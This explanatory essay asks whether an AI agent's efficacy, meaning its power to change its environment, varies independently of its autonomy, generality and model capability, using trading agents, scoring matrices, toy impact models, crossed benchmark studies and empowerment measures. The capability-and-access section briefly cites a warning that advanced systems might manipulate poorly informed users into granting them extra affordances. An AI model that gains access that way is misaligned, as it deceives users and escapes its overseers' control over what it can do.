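# Whether an AI agent's efficacy varies independently of its autonomy, generality and model capability

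## What do efficacy, autonomy, generality and capability mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions. Most of today's agents consist of a language model, tools such as a web browser or a connection to a company's database, and software that manages the model's memory and steps. Agents differ greatly in how much they can change their environment. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call this property efficacy and define it as an agent's ability to perceive its environment and causally affect it. They also describe agents by their autonomy, goal complexity and generality. The preprint appeared in April 2025, and Nature published a version in August 2026. The capability of the underlying model is not one of their four dimensions, so it is open to dispute whether efficacy is a separate dimension or follows from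 model capability.

For example, in May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers link an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the agent can read the account's balances, positions and order history, and buy and sell shares on its own. PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* describes Interactive Brokers' AI as advisory-only. If a customer ran the same version of Claude under both arrangements, it could sell shares with Robinhood's permissions, but under the advisory-only rule it could only recommend the sale, and the customer would have to place the order.

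The model has the same weights and the same knowledge of share prices, but it now has permission to place orders. This is a change in access, meaning the tools, permissions and connections that a deployment gives an agent. The new permission enlarges the agent's action space, which is the set of actions open to it. The size of the account also matters, because the same permission carries higher stakes when the agent trades with someone's pension than when it trades with two hundred dollars.

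Real products rarely allow such a clean comparison. The Decoder noted that when Robinhood's feature appeared, OpenAI's own financial features let ChatGPT analyse a user's data but not trade. In August the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT to live brokerage accounts, but OpenAI may well have changed the model in between. Comparing different models with the same access is also becoming possible. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood's users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models for their agents.

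Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use nearly the same example, contrasting an AI adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can "autonomously execute market transactions worth millions of dollars". The word "autonomously" complicates the contrast, because the trading agent not only has access to the market but also needs nobody's approval for its orders. The OECD's levels of autonomy, reproduced in Lassiter and Bent's survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), begin with a system that makes recommendations while a human decides whether to act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore treat the difference between advising and trading as one of efficacy, while the OECD's scheme treats it as one of autonomy. The two properties can be separated by letting the model place orders only after the customer approves each one. The model then has the same market access as the trading agent, but a human still supervises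 it.

### Autonomy, goal complexity and generality

In the preprint, autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. The autonomy scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. At A.0, the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. An A.1 system automates a single task, and an A.2 system automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. An A.3 system does most things alone but needs input on critical decisions. An A.4 system does everything alone in certain circumstances, and no one oversees an A.5 system in any circumstances.

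Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy differently, as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat this as a decision separate from the agent's capability and its environment. Their five levels follow the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An agent needs skill to do most tasks alone, but it needs none for a developer to leave the user out. They give the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs continuously in the background with nobody watching, which has high autonomy by their definition. Whether it has high autonomy on the preprint's scale is less obvious, since A.1 already covers a system that automates just one task. For the question of efficacy, it seems better to define autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts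 without a person's direction or approval, because that definition does not include skill.

Goal complexity measures how many subgoals, steps and trade-offs an agent can handle. A system at GC.0 has no goal and so isn't an agent. A GC.1 agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, while a GC.2 agent pursues one through a more complex sequence of actions. At GC.3 the agent breaks a goal into subgoals, and at GC.4 it has to balance and order many subgoals, some of them difficult. A GC.5 agent can also generate an unlimited number of its own goals and interpret underspecified objectives. As a rough proxy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest the length of the plans a system can reliably carry out, relative to what humans need for comparable tasks. Goal complexity is the dimension closest to model capability, and they come close to saying so when they write that more capable agents can form or pursue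 more complex goals.

Generality is the breadth of tasks and domains in which an agent works effectively, rated on a scale from G.0 to G.5. A G.0 system cannot do any task. A G.1 system has mastered one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer that skill even to closely related tasks. A G.2 system can handle a family of related tasks, such as board games. A G.3 system works across several different cognitive domains, a G.4 system across most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system across all of them.

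### How the efficacy score works

The preprint builds efficacy from two parts, the agent's causal impact within its environment and the kind of environment it acts in.

Impact has four levels. At the lowest level, an agent can only observe. Minor impact, which the final matrix labels "constrained", means the agent can take only a few actions, or actions with small effects that are usually local and temporary. Intermediate impact means substantial and lasting change across several parts of the environment. Comprehensive impact means the agent approaches full control.

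Environments come in three kinds. A simulated environment has strict boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent can influence the outside world only through people who read its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment, the agent acts on material things without a human in between, and the environment cannot be reset.

To combine the parts, number the impact levels from 0 to 3 and the environments from 1 to 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign each pair a score:

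| Impact | Simulated (1) | Mediated (2) | Physical (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only (0) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Minor (1) | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate (2) | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive (3) | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

They give no formula, but one fits every cell outside the zero row:

efficacy = impact level + environment level − 1

A program with comprehensive control of a simulated world scores 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. A robot that can make only slight changes to a real room scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. An agent with intermediate influence through human readers also scores 3. An E.3 rating alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent has a lot of control over something unimportant or a little control over something important. The formula also gives one step of impact the same weight as one step of environment, which is hard to justify in general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as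 a heuristic, say that the weights may need adjusting to the use case, and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility.

The zero row is an exception to the formula, which would have given 2 to an agent that only observes a physical site. The environment affects the score only when the agent can act in it. This is a small example of interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Perception, which is half of the definition of efficacy, therefore adds nothing to the score by itself.

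In their preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, as a more exact measure of impact. Empowerment is how far an agent can influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, impact would be minor below 0.33, intermediate between 0.33 and 0.67, and comprehensive above 0.67. They don't calculate empowerment for any of their example systems.

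The trading agent, one of the preprint's opening examples, fits the matrix badly. The recommending adviser works through a human, so its environment is mediated. But the trading agent sends orders straight to a broker, without a human intermediary and without moving a tangible object, so its environment is neither mediated nor physical by the preprint's definitions. It is clearly not simulated either.

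Other researchers have scales that handle this case better. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) use "agency" for what a system can perceive and affect, and they rank it in five levels by the operations open to the agent. At the first level, a model only reasons over text someone supplies. The second level adds safe local tools, the third adds read-only access to outside sources, the fourth adds changes that are easy to undo, and the fifth adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. A trading adviser with market data would be at the third level, and an agent that executes trades would probably be at the fifth. The quality of the trades does not affect the ranking.

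*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also leans towards access. Its inclusion criteria draw on the preprint, but in place of causal impact the index uses write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools. These are sensible things to check from public documentation, but they differ from the quantity in the matrix, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as combining impact and environment "in expectation". "Efficacy" can thus mean either the access an agent has or its expected impact, the size of the effect it is likely to have given its access, its capability and the stakes. An incompetent agent with full trading rights has a lot of access, but its expected impact is harder to judge because losing a customer's savings is also an impact.

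### Four published profiles

An agent's scores on the four dimensions make up its agentic profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel publish four:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo is a Go-playing program, and Waymo is a self-driving car. The profiles are illustrations of systems from 2016 to 2025, and none describes a current frontier agent. Two researchers assigned the scores using their own judgement, without running tests.

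Waymo gets an efficacy score of E.4 because it acts directly in traffic, where mistakes are hard or impossible to reverse. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, gets E.2 because it can influence what people think and decide but can't take action online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets E.3 because it can also operate a computer and call other software. These last two systems differ in both their tools and their underlying models, so comparing them can't separate the effect of tool access from that of model capability.

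The preprint gives AlphaGo the lowest efficacy score above zero, even though it credits the system with "complete mastery" of its domain. It bases the score on the fact that AlphaGo can affect only the outcome of a game and cannot change the rules. Read literally, the matrix might suggest E.3, the score for comprehensive control of a simulation. The preprint evidently does not count superhuman skill as causal impact in this case, which bears on whether its definition of efficacy already includes capability.

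### Capability and access

Model capability is how well the underlying model performs tasks when it has suitable tools and instructions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". So a model that would reliably place a sensible order if connected to a brokerage has that capability even if no one ever connects it.

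The most careful treatment of the difference between capability and access comes from researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the term "available affordances" for the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has at its disposal, which is roughly what access means. They then distinguish three sets of behaviours:

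- Absolute capabilities are what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

A model that can browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual capability. Their example of a reachable capability is adding two six-digit numbers, for a model that cannot do the sum itself but can browse to an online calculator. In these terms, the two Claude deployments have the same absolute capability to sell shares, but only the one with trading permission has the contextual capability.

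Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal" because more access doesn't change a system's absolute capabilities, though it does increase its contextual and reachable capabilities. They want more auditing as either absolute capabilities or affordances increase. Reachable capabilities complicate this separation. A deployer grants the initial access, but a more capable system may be able to get itself more, so later access may depend partly on capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting additional affordances.

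Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) make a similar separation for corporate governance in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They rate an agent once for what it can technically do and again for how much autonomy the company allows it. The capability rating limits how much autonomy the agent can be given but does not determine it, so a highly capable agent may be supervised more closely than a weaker one that works within a narrow scope. The permissions mostly concern human supervision, so the framework separates capability from autonomy more directly than it separates capability from access.

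Papers in this literature use "capability" in different senses. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" for the actions an agentic system can execute with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or modifying documents. This is close to an action space, and reading it as model skill would mean misunderstanding the whole framework. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that efficacy depends on the "capabilities of that agent" within its environment, which they explain as the level of control it can exercise over outcomes. The nearest match in Sharkey and colleagues' scheme is contextual capability, which combines what the model can do with what the deployment allows it to do.

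### The claim and the objection

The claim that efficacy is a separate dimension means that two agents with the same autonomy, generality and model capability can still differ in how much they can change their environment, because their deployments give them access to different things.

The objection is that access has no effect until an agent uses it, and that model capability is just the ability to use it well. On this view, efficacy follows from capability once someone has granted the permissions, so it doesn't need a separate dimension.

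The two sides can mean different things by efficacy. The claim that efficacy is independent is most plausible when efficacy means access, and the objection is most plausible when it means expected impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each dimension its own scale and argue that each raises "unique questions" about design, operation and governance. They never claim that the dimensions are uncorrelated, and several of their remarks suggest the reverse. They say that advanced reasoning may raise autonomy and goal complexity together, and that the profile of a single foundation model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. Evidence that efficacy and capability rise together across most deployed agents would therefore not be enough to refute them.

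## What would independence require?

Height and weight rise together too, and they are still two properties. Whether efficacy and model capability are separate in the same way depends on what "independent" means. It could mean any of five things:

- Neither definition entails the other.
- Someone can change either property while holding the other fixed.
- The properties are uncorrelated, so agents with more of one don't tend to have more of the other.
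- Their effects on impact don't interact, so a gain in one has the same effect at every level of the other.
- Someone who already knows one of them still learns something about the agent from the other.

Height and weight fail two of these tests because they correlate and because they interact in their effect on body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Gaining ten kilograms adds 4.4 points for someone 1.5 metres tall and 2.8 points for someone 1.9 metres tall. But neither definition mentions the other property, an adult can gain weight without growing taller, and a doctor who knows a patient's height still has to measure their weight, despite the correlation.

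Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, takes a similar view of a different set of dimensions, including environmental interaction and autonomy. Bent holds that an evaluator can assess each dimension independently, but that the dimensions also interact. In most of the interactions the paper describes, one property helps increase another. For instance, an agent that handles its environment better can operate more autonomously. This would make the two properties correlate, but would not by itself make the effect of one on impact depend on the level of the other.

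For efficacy, the answers depend on which meaning is used. If efficacy means access, its definition is separate from that of capability, since a list of permissions contains no estimate of skill. A deployer can also change the permissions without changing the model. If efficacy means expected impact, the definitions are not separate, because expected impact depends partly on capability. The deployer can still change expected impact while the model stays the same. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect "dramatic spikes in efficacy" when an agent is built into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

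The four published profiles can't settle whether the properties correlate. They leave out model capability, so goal complexity has to serve as a proxy for it. If one treats the levels as ordinary numbers, efficacy and goal complexity correlate at 0.94 across AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Waymo. That is a high correlation, but with only four cases it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The four systems are also illustrations rather than a sample.

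### A task with twenty steps

An example with invented numbers shows how some of the five claims can be true while others are false. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right to move a sum of money. A weak model gets each step right with probability 0.90 and a strong model with probability 0.99. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the weak model completes it with probability 0.90²⁰, or about 12%, and the strong model with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A difference of nine percentage points on each step therefore makes the strong model 6.7 times as likely to complete the whole task.

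Now let the deployment put either $1,000 or $100,000 within the agent's reach, and assume that a failed run moves nothing. Then:

expected impact = access × (success per step)²⁰

| Access | Weak model | Strong model | Strong ÷ weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | undefined |
| $1,000 | $122 | $818 | 6.7 |
| $100,000 | $12,158 | $81,791 | 6.7 |

Efficacy in the sense of access is the left-hand column. Efficacy in the sense of expected impact is the dollar figure in each cell.

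Do capability and access interact here? In dollars they do, and strongly. Replacing the weak model with the strong one adds $696 when the agent can reach $1,000, and $69,633 when it can reach $100,000. But the strong model multiplies impact by the same 6.7 in both rows. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(impact) = log(access) + 20 × log(success per step)

On this scale the better model adds the same amount at either level of access, so there is no interaction. A claim that two factors "don't interact" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale. Dollars are the right scale for an insurer who has to cover the losses, while logarithms are more useful for testing whether capability works by the same rule at every level of access.

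The row with no access falls outside the logarithmic version, because zero has no logarithm. The row also bears on the objection that capability is what turns access into impact. In this model, each turns the other into impact. When neither AI can reach any money, the strong one achieves exactly as much as the weak one.

If the four cells with some access are weighted equally, access and capability are uncorrelated, because each model appears once at each access level. The logarithm of impact still correlates at about 0.38 with capability and 0.92 with access. So in this example, efficacy is uncorrelated with capability when defined as access, but moderately correlated with it when defined as expected impact. Finding that more capable agents have more impact would therefore not be enough, alone, to show that efficacy follows from capability. An agent running on the strong model can be expected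 to move either $818 or $81,791, depending on its access.

The two correlations also depend on the ranges chosen. If access varied only between $1,000 and $2,000, log impact would correlate at 0.94 with capability and 0.34 with access. Capability would also matter more in a longer task. Over 50 steps, the strong model would be about 117 times as likely to succeed as the weak one, so capability would slightly outweigh even the hundredfold difference in access.

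Which factor appears to matter more depends partly on the range of models compared. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the harness, or scaffold, often determines performance on long tasks more than the model does, but it limits this claim to models of comparable frontier capability. Because these models differ little in capability, capability can't explain much of the difference in their results, whatever its effect over a wider range.

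Two of the assumptions are unrealistic. Agents sometimes recover from mistakes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that on the harder questions in a general-assistant benchmark, agents that hit at least one tool error still reached the right answer in 38% to 57% of attempts on average, depending on the scaffold. If both models in the example repaired half of their errors, they would succeed 36% and 90% of the time, and the ratio would fall from 6.7 to 2.5.

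The other doubtful assumption is that a failed run has no effect. If every failed run lost the money instead, the size of the impact would equal the amount of money the agent could access for both models, and capability would affect only whether the impact was good or bad.

### When the scarcer factor sets the limit

In the product model, more of either factor always helps. A bottleneck model works differently, because the scarcer of the two sets the limit:

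impact = the smaller of access and what the model can handle

Suppose the weak model can handle sums up to $5,000 and the strong one up to $50,000.

| Access | Weak model | Strong model | Strong ÷ weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | undefined |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | 10 |

The product and bottleneck models make different predictions when only one factor rises. Under the product model, the better AI model multiplies impact by 6.7 at any level of access, and a hundredfold increase in access multiplies impact by 100 for either AI model. Under the bottleneck model, upgrading the AI model has no effect at $1,000 because the permissions already limit impact. Raising access from $1,000 to $10,000 increases the weaker AI model's impact fivefold, but raising it further has no effect. The ratio between the two AI models'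 impacts therefore changes with access, so the interaction remains even in logarithms. Researchers can look for the pattern the bottleneck model predicts, a range where one factor rises and impact stays flat.

The bottleneck model would also make both sides of the dispute partly right. The claim that efficacy follows from capability would hold for agents with generous permissions and limited skill, and the claim that it depends on access would hold for capable models under tight restrictions.

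Some evidence from scaffolds suggests a bottleneck. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) compares a scaffold for long tasks with a baseline that uses the same model. The gains were smaller in several categories where one ability, such as visual perception, mathematical reasoning or coding, probably decided the outcome. The proposed explanation is that independent checking can catch a wrong result and start a recovery, but can't supply an ability the model lacks. Permissions might behave differently from scaffolds, because an agent without permission to place an order can't place it at all, whereas a poor scaffold usually only makes success less likely.

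### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to try every model with every level of access, which statisticians call a crossed design. Comparing only the weak model at $1,000 with the strong model at $100,000 would show a 670-fold difference in impact, but not how much of it came from the model and how much from the access.

Public rankings of agents test only some combinations of the factors they vary. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where both the model and the scaffold vary. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the leaderboard has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 of the 26 possible pairs, so only one model ran under both scaffolds.

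Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of the rankings on a scale where 1 means that all the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Across the benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete agents reliably and still be a poor guide to which model is better.

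Testing more tasks doesn't solve this. In simplified notation, their formula for the reliability of a model ranking is:

reliability = M ÷ (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. MT measures how much the models' relative standing shifts between tasks, MS measures how much it shifts between scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. In a test with t tasks and s scaffolds, the terms divided by t shrink towards zero as t grows, but MS/s does not change. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The same reasoning should apply to access, so finding out how models compare across levels of access would require testing more levels, not just adding tasks at a single level.

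Fully crossed tests of agents exist, but they mostly vary the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small one, with three models, four scaffolds and 15 customer-service tasks in each cell. Changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-4o's success rate from 0.667 to 0.400, and one scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models. But each task was tried only once, so the difference for GPT-4o is four tasks out of 15.

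Starace ran a much larger test, crossing five models with three scaffolds over 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The preregistered hypotheses included a prediction that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. Starace tested for an interaction between model and scaffold in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) and found a clear one, but not in the predicted direction. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained more from a better scaffold than the other two did. Its accuracy rose from 56% under the worst scaffold to 84% under the best.

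That 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault on the provider's side. Counting those attempts as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty were also incomplete. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so comparisons with it mix the effect of the scaffold with an effect of access.

A third crossed test shows how much the result depends on the choice of scale. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) combined three models with two operating contexts in two domains, healthcare and finance. The poorer context had weak instructions, vague tool descriptions and few guardrails, and the better one improved all three together. Bousetouane assigned the models to capability tiers by class and generation rather than by their test results, which kept the measure of capability separate from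 the measure of efficacy. Each combination of tier and context went through about 1,667 turns of adversarial conversation.

| Model | Turns with a defect, poorer context | Turns with a defect, better context | Fall in percentage points | Defects divided by | Clean turns multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.4% | 52.1% | 46 | 1.9 | 31 |
| Mid | 49.8% | 0.5% | 49 | 92 | 2.0 |
| Strong | 49.0% | 0.8% | 48 | 58 | 1.9 |

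In percentage points, better context helped all three models about equally, so there was hardly any interaction with capability. As a ratio of defects, it helped the mid and strong models far more than the weak one. As a ratio of clean turns, it helped the weak model most. All three descriptions are correct, so a study that reports an interaction, or the lack of one, on only one scale is less informative than it seems.

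The arithmetic is more reliable than the findings. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the test software, and language models did the scoring. Each tier consisted of a single model, and the mid and strong tiers had nearly the same overall defect rates (25.2% and 24.9%). The agents had tools in both contexts, so comparing the contexts does not cleanly isolate the effect of access.

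Counting defective turns doesn't measure an agent's impact. An invented fact in a chat and an unsafe payment would each count as one defective turn, although their consequences could differ enormously. An agent that competently runs something important could also have a very large impact without a single defective turn.

A fair test needs separate measures of capability, access and impact. If a researcher judges capability by how much an agent got done in its deployment, the result also depends on the agent's permissions. It would be better to measure capability by giving every model the same tools in a common test, access by the agent's permissions and spending limits, and impact by the changes the agent made.

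Measuring an agent's task success separately from its security can reveal effects that a single performance score would mostly miss. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method for removing tool privileges that an agent's tasks don't require. Its evaluation recorded both task success and "blast radius", a security term for how far the damage from a compromised system can spread. Removing privileges did not significantly reduce task success compared with full authorisation (p = 0.21), and blast radius was significantly smaller than under the strongest competing method (p < 0.01).

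A drop that isn't significant may still be real. Results also varied little across the four underlying models, with standard deviations of 2.1 percentage points for success and 1.4 for blast radius. This could mean that the method works regardless of model capability, or only that the four models were similarly capable.

The last requirement is that the way agents are selected for the study doesn't itself create a correlation. Suppose a researcher looks only at agents with a noticeable effect, say an expected impact above $500. In the 20-step example, this removes the weak model with $1,000 and keeps the other three agents. Capability and access are uncorrelated across all four agents, but among these three they correlate at −0.5, as if deployers were giving the worse model more money. The correlation comes entirely from the selection, because an agent with a weak model could pass the $500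 threshold only if it had a lot of access. Usage records can mislead in the same way, since people choose which agents to deploy and which tasks to give them.

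## Does the definition of efficacy already include capability?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define an agent's efficacy partly by how much control it has over outcomes and partly by how consequential its environment is. Suppose two agents have the same permission to trade shares and differ only in skill, and one fills in its orders so badly that the broker rejects every one. That agent controls nothing, so by the wording of the definition it has less efficacy than the other.

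This means the definition of efficacy is not fully independent of capability. The dependence runs only one way, because how well a model performs with suitable tools can be defined without mentioning efficacy. It is also partial, because two equally capable agents can differ in efficacy if one works in a more consequential environment.

The goal complexity and generality scores also include capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call goal complexity "a critical dimension of overall agent capability", and their generality scale counts the task domains that an agent has mastered or can operate in successfully. A better model can therefore raise these two scores and efficacy at once, so all three would correlate even if none of them affected another.

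A toy model illustrates how strong this could be. Suppose efficacy is capability plus access, and goal complexity is capability plus the quality of the agent's memory software. If these three ingredients vary equally and independently, efficacy and goal complexity correlate at 0.5. Comparing only agents that run on the same model holds capability fixed, and the correlation falls to zero.

### Access or expected impact

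How Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign scores matters as much as how they word the definition. The difference between the two readings of efficacy, as access and as expected impact, becomes exact with the idea of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions:

efficacy as access = the largest impact any policy could have with the agent's permissions

efficacy as expected impact = the average impact of the agent's own policy

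The agent's skill appears only in the second line.

Go shows the difference between the two readings because its rules fix the available moves. A program that picks legal moves at random has the same access as AlphaGo, since both can play on any of the 361 points of an empty board. But against a professional, AlphaGo would win most games and the random program would lose every game.

AlphaGo's score of E.1 fits the access reading. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it this score because it cannot change the rules of Go, but a random player can't change them either and so would also get E.1. The low stakes of a board game can't explain the score alone, because the matrix already allows for them in its column for simulated environments, which runs up to E.3.

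Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also explain the other efficacy scores mostly in terms of access, and they count Claude's stronger reasoning towards its goal complexity instead. ChatGPT-3.5's influence on what people think is a possible exception, since it presumably depends on how good its answers are. Overall, the scoring fits the access reading, although the definition's wording suggests expected impact. This is fairly weak evidence of what they intended, because AlphaGo is the only one of the four systems for which the two readings would give very different scores.

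Taken literally, the access reading would give nearly every agent enormous access, because "any policy" includes policies far cleverer than any existing system. Some sequence of words from a chatbot would persuade its only reader to do almost anything, and an agent with a keyboard could in principle type a perfect cyberattack. To get useful scores, an assessor has to ask what a user of some fixed level of skill, such as a competent professional, could do with the agent's permissions. This brings skill back into the definition, but the skill level is the same for every agent, so a better model still wouldn't raise the score.

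### Measuring access in bits

Empowerment, the measure that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest for impact, takes the access reading to its logical end. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is a term from communications engineering for the most information a line can carry. Here the agent is the sender, the environment is the line, and the agent's own later observations are the message that arrives. In symbols:

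empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of H(S) − H(S given A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the sensors will register, and H(S given A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

If a panel has four buttons and each reliably opens a different door, pressing them equally often makes the four results equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which button someone pressed removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. In general, perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

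A person who knows which door leads outside and a person who presses at random both have 2 bits of empowerment, because the formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing, regardless of how either person actually chooses. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to people, likewise uses the maximising policy to score a situation, not to predict what the person will do.

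| Panel | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four buttons open four different doors | 2 bits |
| Two of the four buttons open the same door | 1.58 bits |
| Each button opens its own door 70% of the time and each other door 10% of the time | 0.64 bits |
| The buttons do nothing | 0 bits |

The second row shows an advantage of empowerment over counting permissions. A duplicate tool lengthens the list of permissions but leaves empowerment unchanged, because it adds nothing the agent can bring about. Empowerment is also defined without specifying a goal, so it can be used to compare agents that do quite different work.

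The third row could reflect either limited access or limited skill. If faulty wiring opens the wrong doors, the agent has less access. If the wiring is fine but the agent misreads the labels, an assessor who counts the intended button as the action will still get 0.64 bits, while one who counts the button actually pressed will get 2 bits. To keep skill out of the measure, the assessor has to treat the command that reaches the tool as the action.

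Empowerment doesn't account for the stakes of an agent's actions. Four buttons that change the wallpaper and four that open the valves of a reservoir both give 2 bits. It also leaves out effects the agent can't observe, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes. A trading agent that sends orders but gets no information back would have zero empowerment, even while it emptied the account. Counting only observable effects gives perception more weight than the efficacy matrix does, but it is a strange way to judge danger.

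Converting bits to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale from 0 to 1 requires a divisor, and they give no rule for choosing one. The choice can decide the result. On an empty board, AlphaGo has 361 possible first moves, which gives it log₂ 361, or about 8.5 bits. Dividing by the maximum that 361 moves could convey gives 1, which counts as comprehensive impact. But specifying any arrangement of black, white and empty points on the board would take about 572 bits, and dividing by that gives 0.015, which counts as minor. Only the second result fits AlphaGo's published score.

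### What happens when the agent's own choices enter the measure

Even if the formula for efficacy doesn't include skill, the result can still depend on what the agent knows. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, analyze a maze in which an agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. Cheese is placed at random on one side and an electric shock on the other, and an agent that enters either side stays there. The cue reveals where the cheese is.

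At the start of the maze, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and 1 bit of empowerment. After visiting the cue, it can predict a different result from each of its three actions, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, although the maze hasn't changed. An outsider who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.58 bits from the start. An assessor who wants to measure access alone should therefore use the best available knowledge of the environment, not the agent's.

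Wilson and colleagues also consider "actual" empowerment, which allows only the actions the agent would really choose. An agent that always wants the cheese will always take the same route, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout. On the four-button panel, an expert who always opens the right door would have 0 bits, while someone pressing at random would have 2 bits. So including the agent's choices in the formula doesn't guarantee that skill will raise the score.

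The definition of efficacy can include capability when the agent has many different goals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry about its future states when it follows its own policy, and proposes it as a proxy for general capability. In the paper's text-based puzzles, the target changed at random between attempts, so a competent agent had reason to steer towards different states.

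Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid of movable boxes and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The agents had the same moves available either way. Effective empowerment therefore does not measure access, although it has the same name and units as a measure that does.

Effective empowerment is also an imperfect measure of capability. In three of the four areas of WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, its rank correlation with task performance was between 0.83 and 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, visited real websites outside the test in 40% of its Reddit runs, which raised its empowerment even though it failed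 its tasks. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they made many different invalid tool calls and got many different error messages back. The models are also old (GPT-4o and o3 were among the strongest), and only four of them were tested on WebArena.

Comparing effective empowerment with the theoretical maximum is a more promising way to separate access from skill. As Song and colleagues added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum that the puzzle allowed. Reporting both numbers would show how much influence the environment offers and how much of it the agent exerts. Low effective empowerment would still be ambiguous, since an agent may use few of its options because it is incompetent or because it reliably picks the one that suits its goal.

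### Does a better vocabulary settle the dispute?

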